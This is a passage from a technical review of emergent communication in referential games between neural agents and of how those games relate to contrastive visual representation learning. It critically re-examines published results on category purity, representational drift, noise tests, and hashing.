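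Each concept belongs to one of 20 broad categories, such as mammals or weapons. Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the concepts by the symbol that the sender used most often for each. They then measured purity, the share of concepts that belong to the majority category of their group. For example, if one symbol covers six mammals and two weapons, and another covers one mammal and three weapons, purity is 9 out of 12, or 75 percent. Even random groups have some purity, so the researchers shuffled the symbols among the concepts and subtracted the resulting purity.

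Four configurations appear in both versions of the game. The chance levels below come from subtracting the published figures.

| Sender and vocabulary | Purity, same → different pictures | Chance level | Purity above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, 100 symbols | 41% → 45% | 18% → 24% | 23 → 21 points |
| Informed, 10 symbols | 32% → 37% | 15% → 18% | 17 → 19 points |
| Generic, 100 symbols | 19% → 23% | 4% → 16% | 15 → 7 points |
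| Generic, 10 symbols | 21% → 28% | 6% → 16% | 15 → 12 points |

Raw purity rose in all four configurations, and the researchers took this as a sign that the agents were now relying on general properties. But the margin by which purity exceeded chance shrank in three of the four.

The chance levels for the generic sender look wrong, though. Both versions used the same concepts, and this sender used only two or three symbols in each, so its chance levels should be similar. A level of 4 percent is impossible, because purity can't be lower than the largest category's share of the concepts, which is at least 5 percent with 20 categories. If the chance level was about 16 percent in both versions, purity above chance rose in three configurations and fell in one. The purity figures therefore leave the question open. Also training the sender to label images raised purity much more, to 70 percent.

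### Agents that agree with each other more than with their input

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated both versions with the informed sender and examined the agents' internal vectors. Each agent receives a photograph as 4,096 numbers from a frozen visual network and converts them into its own shorter vector.

Vectors with different numbers of entries can't be compared entry by entry, so Bouchacourt and Baroni used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each set of vectors, it computes the cosine similarity between the vectors for every pair of pictures, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It then computes the Spearman correlation between two sets' lists of similarities, which is 1 if both lists rank the pairs in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed.

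In this invented example, the agents agree perfectly with each other and disagree completely with the input:

| Pair of pictures | Similarity in the input | Similarity for the sender | Similarity for the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and fox | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Fox and truck | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Dog and truck | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The sender and receiver score 1 with each other because they rank the pairs identically. Each scores −1 with the input.

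Bouchacourt and Baroni ran each version from 100 random starting points. They counted a run as successful if the agents won at least 80 percent of validation rounds.

| Game and outcome | Runs | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures, successful | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same pictures, failed | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different pictures, successful | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
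| Different pictures, failed | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Successful agents agreed closely with each other but only weakly with the input. The researchers had expected the agents to stay close to the input, because the visual network had already learned to recognise object classes. They suggested that agents have to drift away from the input to communicate. The failed runs in the same-picture game support this, although there were only four. In the different-picture game, however, the failed runs were slightly further from the input than the successful ones.

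In Lazaridou and colleagues' 2018 experiment with computer-generated pictures, agreement between the agents was also higher when communication succeeded, with a correlation between 0.62 and 0.85, compared with 0.15 when it failed.

Bouchacourt and Baroni found that pictures of the same concept became less similar in the sender's vectors than they were in the input. This counts against a harmless explanation of the drift, in which the agents stop registering the differences between dogs because they never have to tell two dogs apart. That would have made pictures of the same concept more similar. In the input, two pictures of the same concept were on average 1.94 standard deviations more similar than a typical pair. In the sender's vectors, the figure was only 0.57 after same-picture training and 1.07 after different-picture training. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell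 from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 for the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

These results are less negative than the paper's conclusion that the agents don't capture conceptual properties at all. Pictures of the same concept were still more similar than average, and the difference was clearer after different-picture training. Different-picture training also had the intended effect for broader classes such as mammals or furniture, raising the figure from 0.61 to 0.75, while same-picture training lowered it to 0.30.

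### Success on random noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni also tested the best run of each version on new photographs and on random noise. Guessing would win 50 percent of rounds.

| Training | Test on same pictures | Test on different pictures | Test on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents can't have been naming objects such as dogs or trucks, because noise contains none. The researchers inferred that the agents hadn't learned any concept-level information in training and were comparing low-level properties.

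In a further test, the sender received 1,000 pairs of noise vectors, with each vector in a pair serving as the target in turn. Its preferred symbol changed with the target in more than 99 percent of pairs. The paper takes this to mean that the sender compares the two inputs instead of naming something about the target alone.

A sender that named targets would also change its symbol in most pairs. If it used M names equally often, two random targets would have different names with probability 1 − 1/M. Senders trained only on the game in 2016 used at most 58 symbols, which gives a probability of 98.3 percent. The result therefore fits relative comparison only slightly better than naming. A more direct test would keep the target and change the distractor, which could change the symbol if the sender were comparing the pictures but not if it were naming the target.

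### What success on noise proves

Agents that only compare pictures with each other may still be using concepts. Suppose both agents score every picture for how animal-like it is, and the sender uses one symbol for "the higher score" and another for "the lower score". When both agents see identical pictures, the receiver calculates the same scores as the sender and always wins. It also wins on noise, because the scoring formula still gives every noise vector a score, though a meaningless one. So success on noise shows that the code works without concepts in the input, but not that the agents ignore concepts when they see photographs.

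This strategy also explains how a sender that sees both pictures can beat the 75 percent limit that applies when two symbols describe only the target. A graded score can distinguish the two pictures in nearly every pair, even when both show animals.

With different pictures, the two agents' scores no longer match exactly. They win if the target's concept comes out on the same side of the distractor's in both sets of pictures. If the scores follow a bell curve and a share r of their variance lies between concepts, with the rest among pictures of one concept, the success rate is

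success = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Share of variance between concepts | Success with different pictures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.86 | 83% |
| 0.97 | 92% |

In Lazaridou and colleagues' different-picture game, the generic sender won 92 percent of rounds using two symbols. Under this simple model, nearly all the variation in whatever the sender compared must have been between concepts rather than between pictures of the same concept.

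The sender's and receiver's photographs of the target have only the concept in common, so if the photographs are new, any success above chance must come from something that varies with the concept. The 83 percent success rate in the replication therefore shows that the code carries some information about concepts. Even the agents trained on the same pictures won 72 percent of these rounds.

But the agents may recognize a concept by its usual background, as with the beagle on grass, rather than by what people mean by it. The experiments don't show how much the agents relied on such cues.

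The 83 percent is also well below the 100 percent that Lazaridou and colleagues reported for the same kind of sender. One reason may be that they seem to have tested on photographs from the training collection, where agents can memorise which pictures go together.

Three features of the design made the game easy to play with noise. There were only two candidates, and the sender saw both, so it could choose a single comparison that separated them. The visual network was frozen, and the noise seems to have replaced its output. If so, the noise never passed through the part of the system that recognises objects. Two random lists of 4,096 numbers are almost certain to be very different, which probably makes them easier to tell apart than many photographs.

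### Noise tests with other designs

Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, changed all three features of the earlier game. The sender saw only the target, the receiver chose among 128 candidates, and the agents trained their visual networks from scratch. Both agents saw the same picture of the target. When they played with images of noise, they won 43.4 percent of rounds with separate visual networks and 84.7 percent with a shared one. Guessing would win 0.8 percent. Success on noise therefore doesn't depend on the earlier game's simple design.

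The same experiment shows why the noise test is a poor measure of categories. Agents with a shared network used symbols that had no significant association with the photographs' labels, while agents with separate networks used symbols that did, even though they also did far better than chance on noise. Success on noise fell to 0.8 percent when the two agents saw differently cropped and coloured versions of each picture during training. But Dessì and colleagues warn that failing to communicate about noise isn't enough to show that symbols have meanings people would recognise.

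In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) examined whether drift explains success on noise. Their sender saw only the target, the receiver chose between two photographs, and both agents used a newer frozen visual network. Again the agents' representations grew more similar to each other and less similar to the input, and the agents communicated about noise better than chance.

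The researchers then added a penalty to the loss:

(1 − sender–receiver score) + (1 − sender–input score) + (1 − receiver–input score)

Each score is a correlation from representational similarity analysis. The penalty stopped the drift without reducing success on photographs, but the agents still did better than chance on noise. Success on noise therefore isn't evidence of drift, since agents can communicate about noise while staying close to their input.

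The penalty also did not improve performance on pairs of pictures that differ in how their objects are related, such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. Kouwenhoven and colleagues trained the agents with distractors from the target's own category, so the agents had little reason to name categories.

Keresztury and Bruni (2020), in *Compositional Properties of Emergent Languages in Deep Learning*, checked the messages for specific content. Each picture contained up to five characters. The receiver saw a different version of the sender's target, with the same spatial relations between characters, and two distractors that each broke at least one of those relations. The agents won about 90 percent of rounds, but classifiers trained on the messages couldn't recover which characters were in the picture. Keresztury and Bruni concluded that the agents were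 communicating about lower-level properties. The messages may instead have described the layout, since listing the characters would not help if the distractors contained the same ones.

### Which objectives reward consistent meanings

These experiments show what particular agents learned. Ben Zion and colleagues instead compared what the best possible agents would do in the discriminative game and in the generative game, which they call reconstruction.

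They call a protocol semantically consistent if stimuli with the same message are, on average, more alike than stimuli in general. Formally, the variance that remains once the message is known must be smaller than the total variance:

Σₘ P(m) · Var[X | m] < Var[X]

Here X is the stimulus and P(m) is the probability of message m.

In reconstruction, the receiver's best output for a message is the average of all the stimuli that share it. The expected loss is then the left side of the inequality, so an optimal sender minimizes that side. This leads to their theorem that if the receiver can compute any function of the message and at least one available sender is semantically consistent, then every optimal sender is semantically consistent.

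In discrimination, the receiver can only guess among the candidates that fit the message. If K of the distractors fit it too, the expected loss is

Σₘ P(m) · E[log(1 + K)]

where K follows a binomial distribution with d − 1 trials (d being the number of candidates) and success probability P(m). This loss depends on how often the sender uses each message, but not on which stimuli share it. With a finite set of messages, any sender that uses them all equally often is optimal, even if it assigned them at random. The second theorem therefore says that in some discrimination games, an optimal sender can be semantically inconsistent.

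Suppose there are four equally likely photographs, each described by a single number. The two photographs of dogs have the values 0 and 1, the two of trucks have 10 and 11, and the sender has two messages.

| Photographs that share a message | Success with one random distractor | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1; 10 and 11 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0 and 11; 1 and 10 | 75% | 25.25 |

The total variance is also 25.25, so the second code isn't semantically consistent, even though it discriminates as well as the first code, which separates dogs from trucks.

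The discrimination result assumes that the sender sees only the target, that the experimenter draws distractors independently, and that the target itself is among the candidates, so it doesn't cover the game in which the agents see different pictures. In the class-level game with one candidate per class, as explained earlier, the optimal messages are the most informative about the class. In theory, showing the agents different pictures therefore does what Lazaridou and colleagues intended, if training finds an optimal solution.

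Ben Zion and colleagues also trained agents on pictures of coloured shapes and on handwritten digits. They compared the variance among pictures that were given the same message with the variance in random groups of the same sizes. The accuracy figures below are for choosing among 41 candidates.

| Data and training | Different messages | Accuracy | Variance below random grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
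| Shapes, reconstruction | 307 | 32% | 48% |
| Shapes, discrimination | 252 | 62% | 18% |
| Digits, reconstruction | 2,524 | 88% | 64% |
| Digits, discrimination | 402 | 79% | 31% |
| Digits, discrimination with distractors from other classes | 287 | 87% | 24% |

The reconstruction agents produced more consistent messages, as the theory predicts. But the discrimination agents also did better than random grouping, so in practice they didn't assign messages arbitrarily. They used fewer messages than the reconstruction agents, although in theory discrimination rewards using as many as possible.

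The last row shows that consistency in this sense isn't the same as learning categories. Drawing distractors only from other digit classes gave the largest gain in purity over random grouping, but it reduced the variance less than ordinary discrimination. The variance is based on distances between images, and two handwritten sevens can differ more in their pixels than a seven and a one. The researchers acknowledge that their results depend on distance being a reasonable guide to meaning.

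### Drawings of a class

A sender that draws makes its code easier to inspect. Mihai and Hare used three versions of their drawing game:

- **Original:** the candidates are the sender's photograph and 99 random ones.
- **Object-oriented, same photograph:** the candidates are the sender's photograph and one from each of the nine other classes.
- **Object-oriented, different photograph:** the sender's photograph is replaced by another of its class.

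Agents trained only to win produced drawings that people couldn't interpret. Mihai and Hare therefore added a perceptual loss, which penalises differences between a frozen visual network's responses to the drawing and to the photograph. With this loss, drawings of the same class varied most in the original game and somewhat less when the distractors came from other classes. They varied least, and looked more like a symbol for the class, when the receiver also saw a different photograph of the class from the one the sender drew. These comparisons were made by eye, but they suggest both changes led the agents to communicate more about the class.

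The effect also depended on the size of the networks. On a dataset with about 100 classes, enlarging the agents' vectors from 64 to 1,024 numbers raised success in the different-photograph game from 50 to 65 percent. With the larger vectors, the sender again drew different chairs differently, although that detail did not directly help the receiver. The smaller network's drawings may therefore have been uniform partly because its capacity was limited.

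In a pilot study, six people took the receiver's place, with ten candidates per round.

| Game and training | Trained receiver, correct photograph | People, correct photograph | People, correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, game loss only | 100% | 8% | 15% |
| Original, with perceptual loss | 93% | 38% | 56% |
| Object-oriented, with perceptual loss | 83% | 24% | 24% |

Guessing would find the right class about 19 percent of the time in the original game, where several candidates can belong to that class, and 10 percent in the object-oriented game. Even allowing for this, people recognised the class less often from the object-oriented drawings. The gap was smaller when drawings had 50 lines instead of 20, with people recognising the class 48 percent of the time in the original game and 39 percent in the object-oriented game. The object-oriented drawings were more uniform within each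 class but no easier for people to recognise.

In a similar test to the one with noise, Mihai and Hare trained agents on photographs of faces and then gave them photographs of animals and vehicles. The agents won 16 or 30 percent of rounds, depending on how the visual network had been trained, both better than chance. The drawings still looked like faces, so their appearance was a poor guide to what they conveyed.

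*Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game* (2021), a parallel project, criticises Mihai and Hare's work for focusing on interpretable sketches without turning them into graphical symbols. This criticism is fair for the perceptual loss but less so for the object-oriented game, where the drawings became more symbol-like.

In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) tested whether independent groups of agents settle on similar drawings. The sender and receiver always saw different images of the same class, and the receiver chose from ten candidates. Each group trained until its members won 95 percent of rounds with handwritten digits, or 60 percent with small photographs of animals and vehicles. Kim then paired senders from one group with receivers from another.

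| Images | Group size | Success within the group | Success with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 95% | 23% |
| Digits | 256 | 95% | 90% |
| Photographs | 1 | 60% | 16% |
| Photographs | 64 | 60% | 46% |

In a group of one, where an agent's sender communicated only with its own receiver, the drawings reliably identified the digit for that receiver but conveyed little to other receivers. Agents can therefore learn to convey a category through marks almost as arbitrary as Lewis's signals.

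As groups grew, their drawings moved closer to reference sketches that Kim had optimised only to resemble the images. Agents whose drawings were closer to these references also communicated better with strangers, with correlations between distance and success from −0.50 to −0.74. Even in the largest groups, the drawings still looked highly abstract to humans. Every group trained with different images, so the experiment shows the effect of group size but not the effect of using different images.

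## Referential games as contrastive learning, and the image classifiers they produce

Showing agents different photographs of the same class requires labelled photographs. Dessì and colleagues considered this a severe limitation, so they instead made two views of a single photograph by cropping, recolouring and blurring it in two different ways. They took this method from contrastive learning, which trains visual networks without labels on a task very close to a referential game.

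### Two altered copies of one image

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, an influential form of contrastive learning. SimCLR takes a batch of photographs and makes two randomly altered copies of each. A network turns every copy into a vector, and training brings the vectors of two copies of the same photograph closer together and moves them away from the vectors of all the other copies. If the batch contains photographs of a dog, a fox and a truck, there are six copies, and each copy of the dog has one match and four wrong options.

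The loss for one copy is

ℓ = −log [exp(sim(a, b)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(a, k)/τ)]

where a is the copy's vector, b is the vector of its match, and k runs over every copy except a itself. Here sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a temperature.

Matching copies is useful only as a way to train a visual network whose representations help with other tasks. Researchers usually test the representations with a linear probe. They freeze the network, train a linear classifier on its representations of labelled images, and measure the classifier's accuracy on new images. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, SimCLR reached 69.3 percent with a standard network called ResNet-50. A version four times as wide reached 76.5 percent, which matched a standard ResNet-50 trained with labels.

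The quality of the representations depends heavily on the choice of alterations. When Chen and colleagues used only one kind of alteration, the network could match copies almost perfectly but learned poor representations. They suspect that cropping alone lets the network match copies by colour, because two crops of one photograph usually have similar colour distributions, which are enough to tell photographs apart. Distorting the colours prevents this. Other settings also improved matching but worsened the representations. One version picked the right copy 92.1 percent of the time and scored 57.0 percent on the linear probe, while another picked it 87.8 percent of the time and scored 64.4 percent.

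### The same loss with a message in the middle

The general form of this loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced for tasks such as recognising which stretch of sound comes later in a speech recording. Given a context c and N samples, one of which (x⁺) belongs with the context, the loss is the average of

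−log [f(x⁺, c) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, c)]

where f can be any positive score. Van den Oord and colleagues describe it as the cross-entropy of picking the right sample. The receiver's loss in a referential game is

−log [exp(z · uₜ) / Σⱼ exp(z · uⱼ)]

where z is the decoded message and uₜ is the encoding of the target. This is InfoNCE with the message as the context and exp(z · u) as the score.

| Part of the loss | In SimCLR | In an object-focused game |
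|---|---|---|
| Context | One altered copy, as a vector | The sender's view, reduced to a message |
| Right sample | The other copy of the photograph | The receiver's view of the target |
| Wrong samples | Copies of other photographs | Distractors |
| Score | exp(cosine similarity/τ) | exp(z · u), or the same with a cosine and a temperature |

Dessì and colleagues' game matches contrastive learning exactly. The receiver compares the message with each candidate by cosine similarity and divides the result by a temperature of 0.1. Samiei and colleagues also describe one agent's self-play loss as contrastive.

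SimCLR and the game differ in how their networks produce the vectors. In SimCLR, one network processes both copies, each copy takes a turn as the context, and the vectors are continuous. In the game, the sender and receiver have different roles and usually different weights, and the receiver gets information about the sender's view only through discrete symbols.

SimCLR needs different copies of a picture because identical copies would get identical encodings, which would allow the trivial solution described earlier. A discrete channel already prevents that solution, but agents that see the same picture can still identify it by low-level features without conveying a recognisable category, which is called hashing. Showing the agents different copies makes many of those features unreliable.

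Van den Oord and colleagues also worked out that if the wrong samples are random draws, the ideal score f is proportional to p(x | c)/p(x). In a game, this ratio is how much more common a candidate is among pictures with the sender's message than among all pictures. If a third of all pictures show dogs and the message covers exactly those, the ratio is 3 for every dog picture and 0 for everything else, so the receiver should divide its probability equally among the dog pictures among the candidates. The ideal ratio doesn't depend on the number of distractors.

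The loss also sets a minimum for how much information the message carries about the receiver's view:

information ≥ log N − average loss

With three candidates and an average loss of 0.41, the message carries at least 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69 nats of information, or about one bit. With 128 candidates, this lower bound cannot exceed seven bits, even if the message carries far more. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE is not a valid way to estimate the amount of information. Their more accurate version did not lead to better representations. A lower loss is therefore weak evidence that a visual network has learned something useful.

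### From matching copies to matching classes

In SimCLR, a second photograph of a dog is a wrong option like any other. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used class labels to make it a right one. Their loss for one copy is

ℓ = −(1/|P|) Σₚ log [exp(z · zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(z · zₐ/τ)]

where P contains every other copy in the batch with the same label, and a runs over all the other copies. If P contains only the second copy of the same photograph, this is SimCLR's loss again. With labels, it pulls all the dogs together, as a class-level game does. Replacing the examples with one learned vector per class then gives ordinary classification.

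| Training method | What counts as a match | What the network compares the image with | Corresponding game |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | A copy of the same photograph | Other images | Object-focused |
| Supervised contrastive learning | An image of the same class | Other images | Class-level |
| Ordinary classification | The right label | One learned vector per class | Classification |

The last step made little difference to accuracy. With a large network, Khosla and colleagues' method reached 81.4 percent on ImageNet, 0.8 points above the best published result for ordinary classification with the same architecture. The method learns no class vectors, so they had to train a linear classifier afterwards.

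How the loss combines several right answers mattered much more. Suppose the batch contains two other dogs. A loss that takes the logarithm of their average probability depends only on the total, so it is the same whether they get 0.90 and 0.05 or 0.475 each. Khosla and colleagues' loss averages the two logarithms instead, giving 1.55 in the uneven case and 0.74 in the even one, so it is lower when the image is close to both dogs. In their comparison on ImageNet, averaging the logarithms gave 78.7 percent accuracy, and taking the logarithm of the average gave 67.4 percent.

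Without labels, the loss pushes two members of a class apart more often when there are fewer classes. With 127 random distractors from ImageNet, only about 12 percent of rounds include another image of the target's class. Treating such rare distractors as wrong changes little, which is consistent with the claim in the title of *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025). With ten classes, about 13 of the 127 distractors in a typical round share the target's class, so a message that only identifies the class usually fails.

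### Hashing and categories on CIFAR-10

Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, such as cars and birds. The receiver had to find the target among 127 distractors, and the sender could use up to five symbols from a vocabulary of 100. Mihai and Hare wanted to know whether the agents were hashing the images or communicating about the kind of object in them.

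They measured this using the receiver's ranking of all 128 candidates. On average, 13.7 candidates belong to the target's class, including the target. If the message fully conveys the class, these images take the top places, and their average rank is (1 + 13.7)/2 = 7.35. If the message is a pure hash, the target comes first and the other images in its class fall at random among the remaining places, so the average rank for the class is about 60.

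Mihai and Hare compared three kinds of visual network: one already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, one left with its random starting weights, and one trained from scratch by playing the game. In the basic game, both agents saw the same picture. In another version, each agent saw a separately cropped and recoloured copy of it, as in SimCLR.

| Visual network | Agents' pictures | Success | Average rank of same-class images |
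|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, frozen | Same | 90% | 46.3 |
| Random, frozen | Same | 93% | 51.7 |
| Learned in the game | Same | 94% | 57.1 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, frozen | Separately altered | 48% | 38.1 |
| Random, frozen | Separately altered | 42% | 47.9 |
| Learned in the game | Separately altered | 72% | 42.4 |

When both agents saw identical pictures, the network that learned in the game came close to pure hashing. Altering the pictures separately for each agent moved its score about a third of the way from 60 to 7.35, past the pretrained network's 46.3 in the basic game, while success fell from 94 to 72 percent. Messages that conveyed only the class would have won 7 percent of rounds, so the agents were still sending a lot of other information.

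Changing only the sender's picture had much less effect. Adding noise left the learned network's average rank at 57.3, and rotating the picture by a random multiple of 90 degrees brought it to 55.8. Mihai and Hare suggest that the sender can learn to undo a change to its own picture alone, but has no simple correction to learn when both pictures are changed separately.

The average rank depends on how the receiver represents the candidates as well as on the message. A network pretrained to recognise cars gives different cars similar vectors. When a message identifies one particular car, the receiver will then rank other cars highly too, even if the message is a hash. This could explain part of the pretrained network's advantage. Shared backgrounds could have a similar effect, for example if many ships appear on blue water.

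Mihai and Hare conclude that the alterations matter more than SimCLR's particular loss, since their game used a hinge loss instead of cross-entropy. But a hinge loss also contrasts a match with distractors, and the choice of loss can considerably affect the visual network. When Chen and colleagues tested a hinge loss in SimCLR, the network scored 50.9 percent on the linear probe, or 57.5 percent with specially chosen distractors, compared with 63.9 percent for cross-entropy.

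### Adding a rotation task

Mihai and Hare gave the agents a second task. The program added noise to the sender's picture and rotated it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and one of the agents had to guess the rotation. A network has to recognise something about cars to tell which way up one should be, so the task may encourage it to represent objects without anyone labelling them.

When the sender guessed the rotation, the average rank fell from 55.8 to 42.9, almost the same as with separate alterations, and the success rate fell from 90 to 72 percent. When the receiver guessed the rotation, the average rank was 48.8 and the success rate was 58 percent. Mihai and Hare explain that the two tasks push the visual network toward different features, because hash-like features suit the game while guessing rotations takes more structured ones.

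Combining the sender's rotation task with separate alterations gave the lowest rank in these experiments, 37.2, with 53 percent success. The target was among the receiver's top five choices 92 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for a message that gave only the class. Mihai and Hare acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the information beyond the class was meaningful, such as the colour of a car, or a hash that survives cropping and recolouring.

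Mihai and Hare's first report, *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games* (2019), had already found that the rotation task helped, with an average rank of 43.4. Those results came from single trained models. The average rank for the basic game with a learned network was 54.0, three points lower than the average over seven runs in 2021, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

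### Training from scratch on ImageNet

Dessì and colleagues trained their agents at a much larger scale, with 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, 128 candidates and one-symbol messages from a vocabulary of 2,048. As in their noise test, the agents had either separate visual networks or a shared one.

The researchers compared the agents with their own SimCLR network. To let SimCLR play the game, they used the position of the largest number in its output vector as the symbol. The table includes a test on 80 classes absent from training and a test in which the agents saw separately altered pictures.

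| Training | Success, familiar classes | Success, new classes | Success, altered test pictures | Linear probe, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures, separate networks | 91.2% | 90.8% | 1.9% | Below 5% |
| Same pictures, shared network | 92.8% | 92.7% | 0.9% | Below 5% |
| Altered pictures, separate networks | 81.5% | 72.0% | 65.6% | 59.0% |
| Altered pictures, shared network | 82.2% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 60.2% |
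| SimCLR | 56.9% | 47.4% | 42.9% | 60.6% |

Agents trained on identical pictures were the most successful when the test pictures were also identical. When the test pictures differed, they did barely better than the 0.8 percent expected from guessing. They were the only agents in the table that could communicate about random noise. These results suggest that the agents were hashing the pictures. Their visual networks were nearly useless for classification.

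The noise test alone is not enough to identify good agents. Dessì and colleagues also trained the "informed" sender from the 2016 photograph game, using a pretrained visual network and 127 distractors. It passed the test even without altered training pictures, doing no better than guessing on noise, but it won only 31.2 percent of rounds with photographs.

A sender that always named the right ImageNet class could win up to about 94 percent of rounds with familiar classes, so the agents' 81.5 percent success rate doesn't show that they conveyed anything more specific. In the test on new classes, there were only 80 classes, and the same strategy could win about 50 percent of rounds. The agents won at least 72 percent, so their symbols must have distinguished between pictures of the same class.

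Agents trained with more distractors won more rounds. Agents trained on altered pictures with one distractor won only 7.3 percent of rounds when tested with 127, compared with 63.2 percent for agents trained with 31 and 81.5 percent for those trained with 127. Training with more distractors also helped in an easier game with a single distractor from the new classes, where agents trained with 127 won 99.4 percent of rounds and agents trained with one won 87.2 percent.

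### What the symbols stood for

Dessì and colleagues used normalised mutual information to measure how well the symbols matched ImageNet's classes. This measure divides the information that symbols and classes share by the average of their entropies, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Agents with separate networks scored 0.58 after training on altered pictures and 0.50 after training on identical ones. Sorting SimCLR's representations into 2,048 clusters gave a score of 0.59.

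These scores overstate how much the symbols reveal about a picture's class. The test set has 50,000 pictures, or about 24 per symbol, and 24 pictures can belong to at most 24 of the 1,000 classes. Even randomly assigned symbols would therefore seem to narrow down the class considerably, and would score roughly 0.5. The score of 0.50 was better than chance in a statistical test, but it can't have been much better.

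The difference is clearer on another measure. WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning, places ImageNet's classes in a tree of categories. Dessì and colleagues took pairs of pictures with the same symbol and measured how close their classes are in this tree, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.18 for agents with separate networks trained on altered pictures, the same as for the SimCLR clusters, and 0.08 for those trained on identical pictures.

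Some symbols stood for recognisable themes that cut across the classes, such as birds on branches, dogs indoors or things that glow in the dark. This helps explain how the agents could handle new classes, since a new kind of bird can also sit on a branch. Each class had 50 test pictures and most symbols covered fewer than that, so the agents generally divided the pictures more finely than the labels do. When the researchers offered 3,072 or 4,096 symbols, the agents still used only about 2,500.

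### What a linear probe leaves open

The linear probes show that a referential game can train a visual network about as well as SimCLR under similar conditions. The same held on three other image collections, where the game's networks scored within two points of SimCLR. Five training runs with different starting weights gave nearly identical results. But Dessì and colleagues trained their version of SimCLR for only 100 passes through the data and compared each picture with relatively few others. Chen and colleagues' best result with the same architecture was almost nine points higher, and the network that Dessì and colleagues trained with labels as a reference scored 76.5 percent.

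A linear probe classifies pictures using the output of the sender's visual network, not the message. In Dessì and colleagues' game, that output is 2,048 numbers per picture, while a symbol carries at most 11 bits. A good score therefore shows that the network's output contains information about the class, but not that the message does. The probe also learns from labelled examples, so a good score doesn't mean that the agents had formed a concept for each class.

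Contrastive training can remove information from a network's last few layers that earlier layers still contain. In SimCLR, the visual network's output passes through a small extra network before the loss compares it, and researchers discard the extra network after training. Chen and colleagues included random rotations among the alterations to the images and trained classifiers to recover the rotation from each network's output. The classifiers were right 67.6 percent of the time using the visual network's output but only 25.6 percent of the time using the extra network's output, where guessing would give 25 percent.

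A low score from a linear probe doesn't prove that the representation lacks the information. In van den Oord and colleagues' speech experiments, a linear classifier identified the speech sound 64.6 percent of the time, and adding one hidden layer raised this to 72.5 percent.

Researchers can find out what the messages contain by training a classifier on them. *Grounded Language Acquisition from Object and Action Imagery* (Kubricht, Yang and colleagues, 2023) did this with human sketches of 20 kinds of object and drawings of 20 kinds of body movement. In the referential game, the receiver had to find the exact picture among 31 distractors. In what the researchers call contrastive learning, which is a class-level game with one distractor, the decoded message had to match a different picture of the same class and not a picture from another class.

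| Pictures | Class recovered from messages, referential game | Class recovered from messages, class-level game |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches of objects | 33% | 88% |
| Drawings of movements | 55% | 87% |

Guessing would be right 5 percent of the time, so the referential messages contained some information about the class. Kubricht and colleagues attribute the large gap to the additional supervision from class labels, but the systems also differed in their visual networks and vocabularies. The referential system used a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet, which may not suit sketches, while the other trained a new network on the sketches. The referential system also had 1,024 symbols available, though it used only about 30, while the other had 32. Because of these differences, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap comes from the change of target alone.

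### Separate numbers for separate features

Visual representations can also be useful because of how they organise information. A disentangled representation uses different numbers for different features, such as one for an object's colour and another for its shape. Denamganaï and colleagues tested for disentanglement in their 2023 game with coloured shapes, where the agents saw one object from different viewpoints.

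One of their measures, the mutual information gap, compares the two numbers in the representation that carry the most information about a feature. The gap is the difference between their amounts of information, divided by the feature's entropy. With five equally common colours, the entropy is 2.32 bits. If one number carries 2 bits about colour and the next best carries 0.5, the gap is 1.5/2.32, or 0.65. The final score is the average over all features.

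Agents trained with the obverter technique did better on several such measures than FactorVAE, a leading method for learning disentangled representations without labels. The comparison slightly favours the game, because the experimenters used their knowledge of viewpoints to pair pictures of the same object. The dataset also contained only 250 simple images. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* cites a related result by Xu and colleagues, in which representations from an image-reconstruction game worked better in later tasks than those from a similar method, β-VAE.

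Denamganaï and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how disentangled the agents' visual representations were and whether each position in a message stood for one feature. The correlations could be positive or negative, depending on the stage of training. One measure of disentanglement, the mutual information gap, was higher when the agents developed their own language than when the researchers supplied a perfectly regular one, but by the other measures disentanglement was greater with the regular language.

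### Discrete messages in newer visual learning

Other researchers have combined emergent communication with representation learning. In *PatchGame* (2021), the speaker describes important patches of an image with discrete symbols, and the listener matches these symbols to another view of the same image. *SimSiam Naming Game* (2024) proposes a unified approach to both fields.

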